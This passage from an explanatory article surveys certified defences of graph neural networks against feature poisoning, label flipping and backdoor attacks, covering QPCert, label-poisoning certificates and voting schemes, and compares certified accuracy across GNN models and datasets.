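1. It replaces the inner problem, training, with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that the weights $\alpha$ satisfy exactly when training has reached its optimum.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each entry of $Q$ could take, given the allowed changes to the features.
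3. It replaces the remaining products of unknowns with linear constraints based on those limits.

The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. The quantity is the test node's score, multiplied by −1 if the clean model's score is negative. If its minimum is above zero, no allowed attack changes the prediction.

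The same programme handles poisoning and backdoors. Suppose a fraudulent account has a similarity of 0.9 to a labelled fraudulent account and 0.4 to a labelled legitimate one, and both training weights stay at 1. Its score is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. An attacker who can poison only the legitimate account might raise the 0.4 to 0.6, which gives a score of −0.3, so the account is certified against poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also alters the account being classified. Its similarity to the legitimate account might then rise to 0.8 and its similarity to the labelled fraudulent one fall to 0.7, which gives a score of +0.1, and the certificate fails.

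A failed certificate does not prove that an attack exists, because QPCert lets every entry of $Q$ take its worst value at once, which may be impossible. Gosch and colleagues compared the certificates with a gradient-based attack, and the results nearly matched for small feature changes but differed more for larger ones.

### Results for poisoning and for backdoors

Gosch and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly no matter which allowed attack is used. They tested on synthetic graphs and on two-class versions of Cora-ML (1,235 papers) and WikiCS (4,660 Wikipedia articles), each with 20 labelled nodes. Their baseline was an MLP, which ignores the graph's edges.

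For poisoning alone, every GNN had higher certified accuracy than the MLP when the attacker could alter the features of all the labelled nodes. When the attacker could alter a tenth of the unlabelled nodes on Cora-ML, nearly all the GNNs still did better than the MLP for changes of up to 0.1, even though the MLP is immune to this attack because it never trains on unlabelled nodes. With larger changes, the GNNs lost their advantage. On WikiCS, altering just 2% of the unlabelled nodes could sharply lower the GNNs' certified accuracy.

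Against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also alters the test node, most GNNs again did clearly better than the MLP, whether the attacker poisoned labelled or unlabelled nodes. Poisoning only unlabelled nodes still doesn't affect the MLP's training, but its prediction depends entirely on the test node's features, which the attacker can now change. A GNN averages those features with the neighbours', which dilutes the change.

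In both settings, GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracy of the GNNs. Gosch and colleagues attribute this to the way their versions of both models add a node's own features at full weight to its neighbours' contribution. SGC, a GCN without the non-linear step between layers, did especially well. Part of its lead may come from QPCert itself, whose limits on $Q$ are more exact for linear models.

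More edges also helped against small changes but hurt against large ones. A well-connected node averages out a small disturbance, but more altered nodes can affect it.

### How far QPCert reaches

QPCert covers bounded changes to the features of existing nodes, with correct labels and no new nodes or edges. It therefore doesn't cover UGBA, DPGBA or BA-Logic, which all attach trigger nodes. BVG comes closer to fitting these conditions because it makes small changes to features and keeps the labels, but its attacker also runs part of the model during training.

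The defender must also know which nodes the attacker could have altered. A result for "10% of nodes" refers to a specified 10% and requires that the rest be verified. A platform that suspects a tenth of its accounts have been altered, but doesn't know which ones, has to treat every unverified account as potentially altered, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

The size of the programme is another obstacle. With $m$ labelled nodes, it has $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables, $2m$ of them binary. That is 541 variables for 20 labelled nodes, and it would be about 289 million for the roughly 17,000 labelled papers in the UGBA experiments on OGB-arxiv. Certifying one node took up to a minute on the two-class Cora-ML graph, but as long as ten hours on the full seven-class version with 140 labelled nodes. The certificates on that version also covered smaller changes. When the attacker poisoned unlabelled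 nodes there, only SGC did better than the MLP.

All these results are for infinitely wide networks. For a network of width $h$, the difference from the SVM shrinks in proportion to $\ln h/\sqrt{h}$, with high probability. This is slow, since going from 64 units to 10,000 reduces the factor only from 0.52 to 0.09. The equivalence also requires the soft-margin loss, so a certificate does not automatically hold for a GNN trained with a different loss.

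### Flipped labels

False labels need a different certificate. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) analyse wide networks as SVMs in the same way, but the attacker flips labels and leaves the features alone, so the kernel stays fixed. Because each label is either +1 or −1, they can rewrite every product in the problem exactly. When this certificate fails, the solution is therefore a real attack on the infinitely wide network.

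On the two-class version of Cora-ML, with 20 labelled papers, one flipped label left 79% of test papers both correct and certified for APPNP, 53% for GraphSAGE and 23% for the MLP. With four flips, no prediction by any of the models could be certified.

Those figures let the attacker choose different flips for each test node. In practice he poisons the training data once, and the same flips have to work against every node he wants to affect. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also calculate a collective certificate, the share of test predictions that must survive even the most damaging single set of flips. For samples of 50 test nodes, the averages were:

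| | Cora-ML, 1 flip | Cora-ML, 2 flips | Cora-ML, 3 flips | Citeseer, 1 flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 65.6% |
| SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% | 69.2% |
| APPNP | 89.6% | 62.4% | 45.6% | 69.6% |
| GIN | 81.6% | 61.6% | 44.8% | 72.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 75.2% |
| MLP | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 65.2% |

The rankings depend on the dataset. GraphSAGE is the weakest GNN on Cora-ML with one flip, but on Citeseer it is the strongest of those listed. Many gaps between GNNs are also smaller than the variation between runs, which was often five to ten percentage points.

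On Cora-ML the certified share then levels off. For the GNNs the paper plots, more than 40% of predictions were still certified at four flips, and a fifth flip barely changed that share. Sabanayagam and colleagues say the cause is unclear. One possibility is that the most damaging flips make the model predict the same class for nearly every node. Predictions already in that class would not change, and in a two-class task they could be close to half of the total.

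This is a training-time guarantee, so it does not cover a trigger at test time. It also assumes the set of labelled nodes stays the same, whereas UGBA gives false labels to nodes that had none. The programme needs three binary variables per labelled node and is practical only for graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer.

### Edges and injected nodes

Certificates for injected nodes cover a threat closer to the main attacks on node classification. Gosch and colleagues list one, *Node-aware bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which covers nodes that an attacker adds to the training graph with any features and edges. It uses random sampling and works with any model, but according to Gosch and colleagues it doesn't apply to backdoors.

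| Certificate | Changes covered in training | Changes covered at test time | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized subsampling | None, but accepts any finished model | Edges | Graph classification |
| Hash-based vote | None, but accepts any finished model | Edges and node features | Graph classification |
| QPCert | Features of existing nodes | Features of the test node | Node classification |
| Label certificate | Labels | None | Node classification |
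| Node-aware bi-smoothing | Injected nodes and their edges | None | Node classification |

Extending a training-time certificate to backdoors is difficult because every model the defender trains classifies the triggered graph at test time. A common approach outside graph learning is to split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a vote, so that a poisoned example affects only one vote. To tolerate the 49 poisoned graphs in Zhang and colleagues' Twitter experiment, a defender would need at least 99 unanimous models, each trained on about ten of the 987 graphs. But the trigger may also cause models trained on clean data to vote for the attacker's class, and the proof accounts only for votes that poisoned data can change.

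Randomizing both the training data and the test input can give a guarantee that covers changes to both, but early results for images were weak. Zhang and colleagues cite a method by Wang and colleagues (2020) whose certified accuracy on images of the digits 1 and 7 fell to zero when the attacker changed three pixels.
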